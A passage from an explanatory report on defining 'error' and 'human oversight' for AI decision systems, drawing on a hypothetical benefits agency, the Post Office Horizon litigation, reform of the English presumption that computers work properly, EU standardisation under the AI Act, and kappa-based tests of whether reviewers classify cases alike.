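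Courts also let some errors stand. American federal courts must disregard an error in a criminal trial if it did not affect anyone's substantial rights, a rule lawyers call harmless error. English law has a comparable rule for judicial review, in which judges examine the lawfulness of official decisions. Since 2015, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would highly likely have been substantially the same without the error. Suppose the system omitted the bad weeks of a claimant who lived outside the agency's area and could never have qualified. A court might criticise the official and let the refusal stand. The vendor's engineers would still want to know about the omission, because a similar one could affect the outcome for a claimant who lives in the area.

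A successful appeal does not prove that anyone at the agency made a mistake. The tribunal may believe testimony the claimant gave at the hearing, which the official had no chance to hear. Appeals are also directed at the agency that issued the decision and seldom involve the vendor.

### Official error and claimant error

Benefit managers classify mistakes mainly by who caused them, because this can determine who bears the cost. British regulations define an official error, roughly, as a mistake by the department's staff that nobody outside the department caused or materially contributed to. They exclude a mistake of law that comes to light only through a later court ruling. In the government's statistics, a claimant error occurs when the claimant, without meaning to deceive, gave inaccurate or incomplete information or failed to report a change. With Personal Independence Payment, a British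 disability benefit, the department can usually reclaim an overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something that mattered. With Universal Credit, it can reclaim the money even when its own staff made the mistake.

It is unclear where the vendor fits in this scheme. If the system misreads a letter and an official relies on that misreading to grant a claim, the vendor, which is outside the department, has contributed to the mistake. Read literally, the regulation might then not treat it as an official error. A tribunal would probably resist that reading, since it would let an agency escape responsibility by buying software, but a drafter should not leave the point to a tribunal.

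These categories also leave out wrongful refusals. The UK government estimates benefit fraud and error each year by checking a sample of benefits already in payment, which excludes anyone the department wrongly turned away.

### Five totals for one year

When the agency's reviewers check the recommendations, they correct 120 of the 400 wrongful refusals and 60 of the 300 wrongful grants, but they also turn 40 correct grants into refusals. This leaves 320 wrongful refusals (400 − 120 + 40) and 240 wrongful grants (300 − 60), or 560 wrong decisions. Ninety of the wrongly refused people suffer documented harm, such as eviction or a hospital admission, and 50 win appeals. The vendor finds that 30 of the 700 wrong recommendations depart from its specification.

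| "Errors" | What the figure counts | Who would be likely to report it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Wrong recommendations | The vendor's machine-learning team | Everything the reviewers put right or got wrong |
| 560 | Wrong final decisions | The agency's quality team | The 180 wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected |
| 90 | Wrongly refused people with documented harm | A clinician or safety officer | Wrongful grants, and harm that nobody wrote down |
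| 50 | Wrongful refusals overturned on appeal | The tribunal | Anyone who did not appeal |
| 30 | Recommendations that depart from the specification | The vendor's software engineers | The 670 wrong recommendations that the specification permits |

An honest annual report could list any of these figures under "errors". A minister using the tribunal's figure could tell parliament that the agency made errors in 0.5% of claims, while the charity's figure for entitled claimants was 10%. If the contract made the vendor pay for "errors" as its own lawyers had defined them, the vendor would pay for 30 errors.

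The smaller totals are not all subsets of the larger ones, either. The 560 wrong decisions consist of 520 wrong recommendations that nobody corrected and 40 mistakes that the reviewers introduced. If some of the people affected by those 40 mistakes became homeless, they are among the 90 but not among the 700, so an investigator who started from the list of wrong recommendations would miss them.

The vendor's and the agency's error counts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the vendor improves the system the following year and wrong recommendations fall to 600. Reviewers trust the system more, correct only 20 of the wrong recommendations, and introduce no mistakes of their own. The agency then makes 580 wrong decisions. The vendor correctly reports that errors fell by 14%, and the agency, also correctly, that they rose by nearly 4%.

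### "Bugs, errors or defects" at the Post Office

A dispute of this kind, over the Horizon accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, went on in the English courts for years, and many people lost their livelihoods. Horizon did not use AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The Post Office generally required subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, to make up any shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, cites a reported figure of more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 to quash them.

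In a case led by Alan Bates, 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), by the barristers' chambers Henderson Chambers, summarises their argument. The subpostmasters said the shortfalls were not real and came from bugs, errors or defects in Horizon, some other problem with the system, or the way the Post Office had trained them. That list mixes several professions' ideas of error. A shortfall caused by poor training would be something like a use error, and an engineer would find no fault in the code.

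The parties agreed a list of questions for the court. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, these included whether bugs, errors or defects could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, and whether Horizon was "robust". Because the parties treated "bugs, errors or defects" as a single phrase, the judge did not have to classify each problem as one of the three. The important question was whether a problem could make a branch's accounts wrong. The High Court (2019), in a judgment by Mr Justice Fraser, held that such problems could, and that they had done so many times.

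Even then, the bugs were hard to count. The two sides' experts looked at the same records and agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies. A discrepancy that the Post Office later corrected by hand might not count as "lasting", just as a wrong recommendation that a reviewer corrects is not counted as a wrong decision.

The Post Office's description of Horizon as "robust" caused more trouble than the word "bug". To an engineer, a robust system keeps working acceptably when something goes wrong, so it can contain many faults. To a jury, the word suggests that the figures are right. Horizon handled millions of transactions a day, and could process nearly all of them correctly and still leave one branch thousands of pounds short. During the trial, a blog post from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, *The use of the word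 robust* (2019), compared the Post Office's claim with a typical software licence, in which the customer accepts that software in general is not free of errors and that their existence does not breach the licence. Software companies used these terms to protect themselves in case their products contained errors, a possibility that defendants struggled to get courts to consider.

The court was asked whether Horizon was robust "and extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls", which gave "robust" a more specific meaning. The judge answered separately for each version of the software. Henderson Chambers reports that Horizon was "not remotely robust" in its first decade, that the version introduced in 2010 was slightly more robust, and that the version in use from 2017 was better again. A *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), prepared for the Post Office, identified the finding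 that the current system was "relatively robust" as the one positive result and admitted that the Post Office had lost on virtually every other point. Because that finding covered only the current system, it was positive for branches using Horizon in 2019 but did not help defend a conviction from 2005.

### What the vendor already knew

Fujitsu's support staff kept the Known Error Log, a database of recurring problems and how to deal with them, and a record of individual calls. Both became central to the case, although the Post Office had at first disputed whether the log was relevant. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the problems and the years in which they affected branches.

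One of them, the Callendar Square bug, is named after a branch in Falkirk, Scotland. It could prevent transactions recorded at one counter from appearing at another, so that staff entered a transfer twice. In 2006 a Fujitsu specialist wrote that the problem had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks. Another bug appeared in 2010 and made some branches' accounts seem to balance when they did not. According to notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the problem became widely known, and it might affect court cases in progress. That same autumn, prosecutors told a jury that Horizon was robust, and the jury convicted a subpostmaster, Seema Misra, of theft.

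A later case shows how the same event can be classed as a software fault or a user's mistake. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington, also in Scotland, scanned in a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Her accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. A hurried investigator could call this user error, since she pressed the key too often. A device-safety specialist would call it a use error that the screen's design made likely, and an engineer would look for the fault that let Horizon record one delivery four times. When Fujitsu investigated, it found 112 such occurrences in 88 branches over five years.

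Anyone drafting a definition of error can learn from how the Post Office used the word "shortfall". It should have described a difference between the cash in the branch and the figure in Horizon. Before anyone had investigated, the Post Office treated it as a finding that money was missing and that the subpostmaster was responsible and had to replace it.

### The presumption that computers work properly

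Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Courts would instead presume, without evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (1997 report, quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). The commission made clear that this included computers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office had asked for it.

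The phrase "in order" blurs engineers' distinction between faults and failures. A computer can contain dozens of faults and still be "in order" while none of them is causing a failure. A defendant needs to know whether a fault affected a particular set of figures on a particular day, and the machine's general condition is weak evidence of that.

A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence. But the best evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and a subpostmaster could see only the branch's screen and printouts. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* records that Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted in the Lords in early 2026 that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" to defendants. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described June Tooby, who had used Capture, a system that came before Horizon. She defended herself in court and explained to the judge why the computer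 was wrong, but the judge dismissed the idea.

It is less clear how much of the harm the presumption itself caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports the view that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof, though the journalist who wrote it knew of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. Other rules could have a similar effect. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000, the judge in 2007 held him to the accounts he had signed, so he had to show that they were wrong. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and disclose what it knew. Abolishing the presumption would not by itself have put the Known Error Log in front of a jury, though it might have made the prosecution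 look for it.

### Where reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the rule. The proposals, as Mayer Brown describes them, would separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records, and keep the presumption for the latter. The outcome would again depend on a definition. Lawal, Paul and colleagues' *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) proposed replacing "computer evidence" with "software-generated digital evidence". A text message would count as recorded evidence and a Horizon shortfall as software-generated. A photograph that a phone has sharpened automatically is harder to classify.

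The call for evidence closed in April 2025, but no prompt change in the law followed, and members of the Lords tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to force one. The first version of their amendment, debated in February 2026, would have made prosecutors reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron argued that computer evidence is too pervasive to be allowed to stay above the law. Levitt objected that the amendment was far too broad. Criminal courts see computer evidence every day, such as text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driving-licence agency, and she feared that the courts could come to a standstill. Earlier ministers had resisted change on similar grounds. Levitt saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or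 mainly on a computer's output.

A narrower amendment in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Hansard, Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France expects proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to have met formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning. The sponsors nevertheless withdrew the amendment because they expected the minister to act through the rules of criminal procedure. Kidron called that plan a "quick fix" and, according to Hansard, asked how a person could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

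On 1 May, the committee that writes those rules considered a draft about complying with existing law on hearsay and on computer output that depends on information a person has entered. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's next set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Neither step removed the presumption, and Arbuthnot had already pointed out that a change to the rules would leave it in place.

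The presumption fits AI systems even less well. The benefits agency's system produced 670 of its 700 wrong recommendations while meeting its specification. A court could correctly presume that the system was "in order" on the day it misread the claimant's letter, but this would not show whether it had read the letter properly. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has argued that AI needs additional certification against international standards. Certification would help show how often a system is wrong, but a court would still need evidence about the individual case.

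### Recording the layers separately

The professions are unlikely to give up their own definitions, and they have no need to. The agency can instead stop using "error" by itself in shared records and split each case into four entries. For the claimant with multiple sclerosis, if the specification asked only for her diagnosis and medication, these would be:

| Entry | What it records | In her case |
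|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Whether the output fitted the evidence the system had | Wrong: the summary left out the bad weeks and the system recommended refusal |
| Decision | Whether the final decision fitted the law and the evidence | Wrong: the agency refused someone who was entitled |
| Harm | What happened to the person as a result | Months without the money, and anything else she can document |
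| Cause | What contributed, who found this, and how certain they are | A specification that ignored fluctuating symptoms; a clinician and an official who each relied on the other; no software fault found so far |

Each profession can use this record to find the errors that concern it. The vendor's engineer can find departures from the specification under "cause", the machine-learning team can count wrong recommendations, and the clinician can look at harm. A lawyer can see whether the decision was wrong on the evidence the official had or only on evidence that emerged later. The record should state which of these applies whenever a tribunal has heard new evidence. The record also covers the reviewers' own mistakes, such as the 40 cases in which reviewers made the wrong decision despite a correct recommendation.

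Cause comes last because it takes longest to establish and people are tempted to infer it from the other entries. A case can have several causes, so the entry should allow both "software" and "user". It should also name the person who made the finding, since a vendor investigating its own product or an agency investigating its own staff has an interest in the answer.

The strongest practical objection is that the people doing the reporting do not have time for all this. If an entry takes ten minutes, recording every claim would take about 1,667 hours, more than twice the 800 hours that the agency's reviewer has for reading files. Filling in forms would also leave less time for letters. Complicated forms may also discourage people from reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed a sample of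 patients. Staff had not regarded most of the unreported events as reportable. That finding supports clearer definitions, but it also suggests that busy people may struggle to apply fine distinctions at the end of a shift.

The agency can reduce the burden by opening a record only when a reviewer overrides the system, a claimant wins an appeal, or someone reports harm. In the example, that means 220 overrides, 50 successful appeals and 90 reports of harm, or at most 360 records. At ten minutes each, they would take 60 hours, enough time for the reviewer to read 144 files. The agency's software can fill in the recommendation and the decision, and a caseworker can add a sentence on what is known about harm. Someone with more time and training can investigate the cause.

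This cheaper version misses wrong recommendations that nobody noticed, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of claims. If staff must choose a cause before they can submit the form, many will pick whatever is quickest to justify, such as "user error", which requires no access to the vendor's code. The form should therefore accept "not yet known", and the agency should not demand money from anyone while that is the answer.

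## Agreeing on the wording and testing that people apply it alike

The benefits agency's four-entry record is useful only if an official and a clinician who read the same file would fill it in the same way. The agency therefore needs wording that every profession accepts and evidence that they all apply it alike. Most definitions for AI systems have come from four kinds of process.

| Route | Steps | Participants | Main strength |
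|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation (in the EU) | The Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council amend and adopt it, and courts interpret it | Politicians, governments and judges | It binds everyone, including a vendor that dislikes it |
| Technical standard | A committee writes a draft, the public comments, and national standards bodies vote | Experts whom the national bodies appoint | It can be exact enough for engineers to build and test against |
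| Expert seminar | Participants argue over concepts and hard examples for several days, then write up the result | Researchers whom the organisers invite | People quickly discover that they mean different things by one word |
| Delphi method | Panel members rate proposals anonymously, see how the group rated them, and rate them again | A panel that represents the groups concerned | A junior nurse can safely disagree with a famous professor |

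Legislation is slow and often vague. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final version appeared in July 2024 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Politicians who disagree can settle on wording that each side interprets differently. Under Article 14, for example, overseers should be able to detect anomalies, but the article doesn't specify what share they should catch.

Standards committees also take years, and a large company can spare the time more easily than a charity or a tribunal. Seminars are quicker, but nobody who didn't attend has to accept the result, so the benefits agency can ignore the definition of oversight from the Dagstuhl seminar.

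Medical researchers often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) used it to write CONSORT-AI, a guideline on what researchers should report about clinical trials of AI systems. They started with 29 candidate items and invited 169 experts to rate them from 1 to 9. In the first round 103 people replied, and 91 of them took part in the second. A group of 31 then met for two days, discussed each item and voted anonymously. To be included, an item needed at least 25 of the 31 votes (80%). The guideline has 14 new items, and another 34 people tried out the checklist.

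Under one of those items, researchers should describe any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors. The experts agreed that errors matter but did not agree on what counts as one, and the guideline's glossary leaves each research team to specify this. That is reasonable for a guideline that covers many kinds of AI system, but two trial teams can follow it faithfully and still publish error counts that can't be compared.

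A high threshold can also hide a split between professions. If a panel of 100 includes 15 judges, a definition can pass with 85% of the votes even though every judge rejected it. An agency that wants a shared definition should require 80% within each profession as well as overall.

### Europe's draft standard on human oversight

The EU combines legislation with technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems on topics including human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must prove that its system breaches the requirements the standard covers.

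This could make the standard's definitions matter more in practice than the Act's own wording. Suppose the standard let a vendor call a button an "override" when it only recorded the official's objection. A regulator who thought the official must be able to stop the refusal would then have to prove it.

The draft European standard on oversight is prEN 18229-3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that is not specific to any sector. It is mainly for vendors, the organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

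The committee has reorganised this material more than once. In December 2025, a single draft covered oversight, logging and transparency, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. By March 2026, a separate part covered only oversight and transparency, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards body. Oversight now has its own part. Britain's standards body issued the draft of that part on 30 July, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Germany's followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The committee has not yet finalised the standard.

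DIN's published contents list includes a section of terms for human oversight and three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover overload, testing for automation bias, and systems that act too fast for a person to intervene.

The draft also has separate clauses for "disregard", "override" and "reverse", which Article 14 lists together. In the benefits agency, an official could disregard a recommendation by deciding the claim from the letter alone, override it by changing "refuse" to "grant", and reverse a refusal by reopening the claim after the decision had gone out. The agency's present software might allow only overriding, and a contract that provided for "override" would not show that the other two were missing.

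### Speeding up the work

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one in August. That October, their technical boards adopted exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The usual working groups would see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment.

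CEN and CENELEC can also skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves months, but it could leave a flawed definition in use. A judge might point out during the enquiry that a term makes no sense in an appeal, and vendors might still write it into contracts before anyone corrects it. CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as a temporary response to urgent demand.

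The first standard cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, which sets out how a company that provides AI systems should manage quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. An auditor can use EN 18286 to check how the benefits system's vendor organises its work, but the agency must wait for prEN 18229-3 to get a standard vocabulary of oversight.

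ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023, might have saved the committee some work if it had defined risk as the AI Act does. The European Commission rejected it as a basis for meeting the Act's rules on quality management, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A late product launch that would harm no one could therefore be a risk under the ISO definition but not under the Act's.

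JTC 21 faces similar problems among its own drafts. ETUC reports that one of its groups looks for gaps and inconsistencies in terminology across projects. The committee is also preparing an overview of key terms, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this as purely informative, so following it will not bring a presumption of conformity. The international bodies ISO and IEC have drafted their own guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which covers "human control and monitoring" of AI systems. A vendor that sells worldwide may eventually have to specify which definition of "human oversight" its contract uses.

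### Who chooses the words

Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Four EU-funded organisations follow its work on behalf of small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). These organisations have limited means. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the Commission for all its standards work, not just AI.

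Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. These results don't settle the dispute, because the Commission itself could see only which national body had appointed each expert, and an "independent" consultant may have a large technology company as a client. The categories also leave out the experts' professions, so JTC 21 could have many members from public authorities but nobody who has decided a benefit claim, treated a patient or heard an appeal.

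The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because private companies are the main users of these standards and drafting them requires technical expertise. This argument is persuasive for a method of measuring accuracy, but less so for a word such as "override", which officials and judges will also have to apply.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the committee chose a definition. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with the organisations that take part. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but that this did not extend to drafts or minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. If a vendor and an agency later disagree about whether reopening a claim counts as "reversing"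 a decision, they will have no public minutes to consult.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how. Her office publicised the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

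The Commission does not have to follow such suggestions, but Parliament and the Council could make some of this openness compulsory through the new regulation on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed. Adach (2026) discusses the proposal for the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### Should every sector use the same words?

A sector-neutral definition helps a vendor that sells similar software to hospitals, courts and benefits agencies, because it can build one override function and write one manual. It also helps the claimant, whose case passed from an engineer's system to a clinician, an official and a judge. Separate definitions for technology, health, welfare and justice would have repeated the misunderstanding at every handover. A regulator comparing incidents in hospitals and benefits offices also needs a common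 term for what they are counting.

Neutral words get their practical meaning from the setting. In a benefits office, "reversing" a refusal means reopening the claim and paying the arrears. A hospital cannot reverse a drug dose that a patient has already absorbed, so it needs to stop the dose in time. "Timely intervention" might mean seconds in intensive care and several days in a benefits office. A wording that covers both may be so general that each profession keeps using its old meaning while believing it has adopted the new one.

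Even the draft European standard has a separate clause for remote biometric identification, with its own requirements for the competence and independence of the people who review matches. The committee had little choice, because the AI Act has a special rule for such systems, but the clause shows how a general standard can add requirements for a setting that needs them.

Another difficulty is that, under the Commission's checklist for these standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an organisation's competence or resources. A standard can easily require a vendor to show the consultant's whole letter beside the recommendation. Requiring an agency to give each official 25 minutes to read the letter is much harder, although that time may determine whether anyone notices the missing bad weeks. The draft does let vendors specify measures for the deployer to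 carry out, so a vendor could at least state how much reading time it assumes users will have.

It is probably best to give each term a short, neutral definition, with examples and limits for each sector. In every sector, "override" could mean replacing or cancelling the system's output. A benefits agency could then add who may do it, how long they have, and what happens to a letter that has already been sent. The examples should include borderline cases, because people rarely disagree about the obvious ones.

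### Classifying the same hundred claims

People can approve a definition unanimously and still apply it differently. To check for this, the agency can give people from each profession the same written cases to classify independently. The cases should leave out how anyone else classified them, and participants should be able to answer that a case doesn't contain enough information.

Suppose an official and a clinician use a draft definition of "error" to classify 100 contested claims, which a claimant or reviewer had questioned. They then do the same for 100 routine claims. Simple agreement is the share of cases in which they gave the same answer. But two people who guessed would also agree some of the time, so researchers often calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

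kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| | 100 contested claims | 100 routine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "error" | 20 | 2 |
| Neither says "error" | 60 | 88 |
| Only the official says "error" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the clinician says "error" | 15 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
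| Agreement expected by chance | 0.575 | 0.870 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The official says "error" in 25% of the contested claims and the clinician in 35%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "error" in 0.25 × 0.35, or 8.75%, of cases, and both would say "no error" in 0.75 × 0.65, or 48.75%. They would therefore agree on 57.5% of cases by chance. They actually agreed on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53.

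In the routine claims, each of them says "error" only 7% of the time. Two people who answered at random at that rate would agree in 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 87%, of cases, almost always because both said "no error". The observed 90% is only about three percentage points higher, so kappa falls to about 0.23.

*High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) examines this pattern. The official and the clinician gave the same answer more often than before because there were more claims in which neither saw a problem. The low kappa reflects this, though it can look like a flaw in the statistic. At least one of them saw an error in 40 of the contested claims, and they agreed on 20 of those. At least one saw an error in 12 of the routine claims, and they agreed on only two. An agency that reported "90% agreement" would conceal that its staff hardly ever agreed on which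 routine claims contained errors.

The low figure is also very uncertain, because it depends on so few cases. By a common approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.71 for the contested claims, and from below zero to almost 0.7 for the routine ones. A test therefore needs many cases that might be errors, even if the set then differs from the agency's normal workload.

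A target such as "kappa of at least 0.6" is unwise in a contract that does not specify the mix of cases, because a vendor or agency could raise the figure by choosing different files. The familiar labels for kappa do not solve this. Landis and Koch (1977) called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Publishing the four counts is better, because anyone can calculate the rest from them.

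One official and one clinician are also too few to compare their professions. If two clinicians agree with each other no more than either agrees with an official, the disagreement has little to do with profession. Each profession should supply at least two raters, preferably more. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the calculation to larger groups. The agency should also have people classify a similar set of cases using their own understanding of "error" before they see the definition, so that it can tell whether the new wording improved agreement.

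### How well reviewers agree in practice

Medicine has decades of experience with such tests. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) had doctors review the records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on whether medical care had injured the patient, but only 0.24 on whether the injury was due to negligence. Some of that gap may arise because negligence is rarer than injury, which can lower kappa, but negligence also requires a judgement about how good the care should have been. This supports keeping "harm" and "cause" as separate entries in the agency's record, since a single "error" box would combine a judgement on which reviewers may agree fairly well with one on which they probably will not.

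In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 trained doctors carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. They rated almost 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable. Reliability for two reviewers was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The disagreement also affected the overall estimate. The reviewers estimated that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with optimal care. After allowing for variation between reviewers and for how ill the patients already were, the researchers estimated that only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good cognitive health.

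A broad definition can produce very little agreement. The family doctors in Elder and colleagues' study split almost evenly over the dropped blood tube, so two of them chosen at random would agree only about half the time, no more than expected by chance.

Researchers have reported much better agreement on some AI failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in programs where several AI agents work together into 14 types. Three people classified the same records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions between rounds, reaching an average kappa of 0.88. But these raters had helped to shape the definitions and had a full record of what the agents did. Nobody's job or compensation depended on the answer. Newcomers with only a complaint and a refusal letter would probably agree less often.

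Real incidents are harder to classify because the public evidence is often thin. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a public collection of more than 750 incidents and two schemes for classifying them. They concluded that some incidents are structurally ambiguous and that editors cannot avoid all uncertainty. The benefits agency would face the same problem. If its system omits the bad weeks from 100 letters, one person could reasonably record a single incident with 100 victims, and another could record 100 incidents. The definition has to specify which way to count, or the annual totals will depend on who filled in the form.

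### What to do when raters disagree

Having raters discuss cases until they agree can create a false impression of reliability. Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality*. Thirteen doctors reviewed 95 records of patients with seriously abnormal laboratory results and judged whether medical care had caused the abnormalities. They discussed each record in pairs and rated it again. Doctors then agreed much more with their partners but only slightly more with doctors from other pairs. Reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, and from 0.36 to 0.40 between doctors from different pairs.

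Members of a seminar or drafting committee may come to understand a definition in the same way through weeks of conversation that future users will never hear. People who had no part in the drafting should therefore do the final test, using only the written definition and examples.

Discussion is still useful for finding out why people disagreed. Among the contested claims, the clinician alone saw an error in 15 cases, and the official alone saw one in five. This imbalance suggests that the clinician is using a broader definition of error. Perhaps in most of the 15, a reviewer corrected a bad summary before the refusal went out. The clinician would count these as near misses, and the official would see nothing wrong with the decision. The remedy is to ask about the recommendation and the decision separately. An even split would have given the agency more reason to suspect incomplete files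 or careless reading.

Raters can disagree because information is missing rather than because a word is unclear. If one rater assumed that the official had opened the consultant's letter and the other assumed the opposite, the agency needs a log that shows whether the official opened it, because rewriting the definition of "oversight" will not resolve the disagreement.

Some disagreements remain after everyone has the same facts and understands the words. An official may think that a refusal was reasonable on the evidence available that day, while a clinician thinks that any competent person would have asked for more. They disagree about how much care a claimant deserves, and a vote among raters is a poor way to settle that. Someone with the authority to set the standard should do so, publish the reason, and add the case to the definition as an example. The agency should then test the revised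 wording on new cases, because raters who see the old ones again may remember the approved answers.

In everyday use, a third person can decide the cases on which two raters differ, but the agency should keep the original classifications. If it stores only the final label, a case that split the raters will look as certain as one everyone found obvious, and a minister or court may later rely on it too heavily. Agreement can also decline as staff leave and new kinds of claim arrive. To check for this, a second person could reclassify one in ten of the agency's 360 yearly records without seeing the first answer. At ten minutes each, this would take six hours. Thirty-six records are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but enough to show which words people have begun to read differently.

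## Putting the definitions into contracts, logs and incident reports

A definition obliges no one to act, even if everyone applies it the same way. A checkable duty specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, and which record will show it. "The agency ensures human oversight" would be hard to enforce because an auditor could not tell whether the agency had done it. "Before a refusal goes out, the named official opens the consultant's whole letter and records a reason" is easier to enforce because the auditor can pick 50 refusals and count how many comply.

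### The Dagstuhl template, filled in for the agency

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a form with twelve fields. Four describe the task, four the oversight and four the process of overseeing. An organisation completes the last eight separately for each kind of oversight it uses. The table shows them filled in for real-time oversight of proposed refusals, assuming the agency has now assigned this check to the official.

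| Field | What it asks for | The agency's entry |
|---|---|---|
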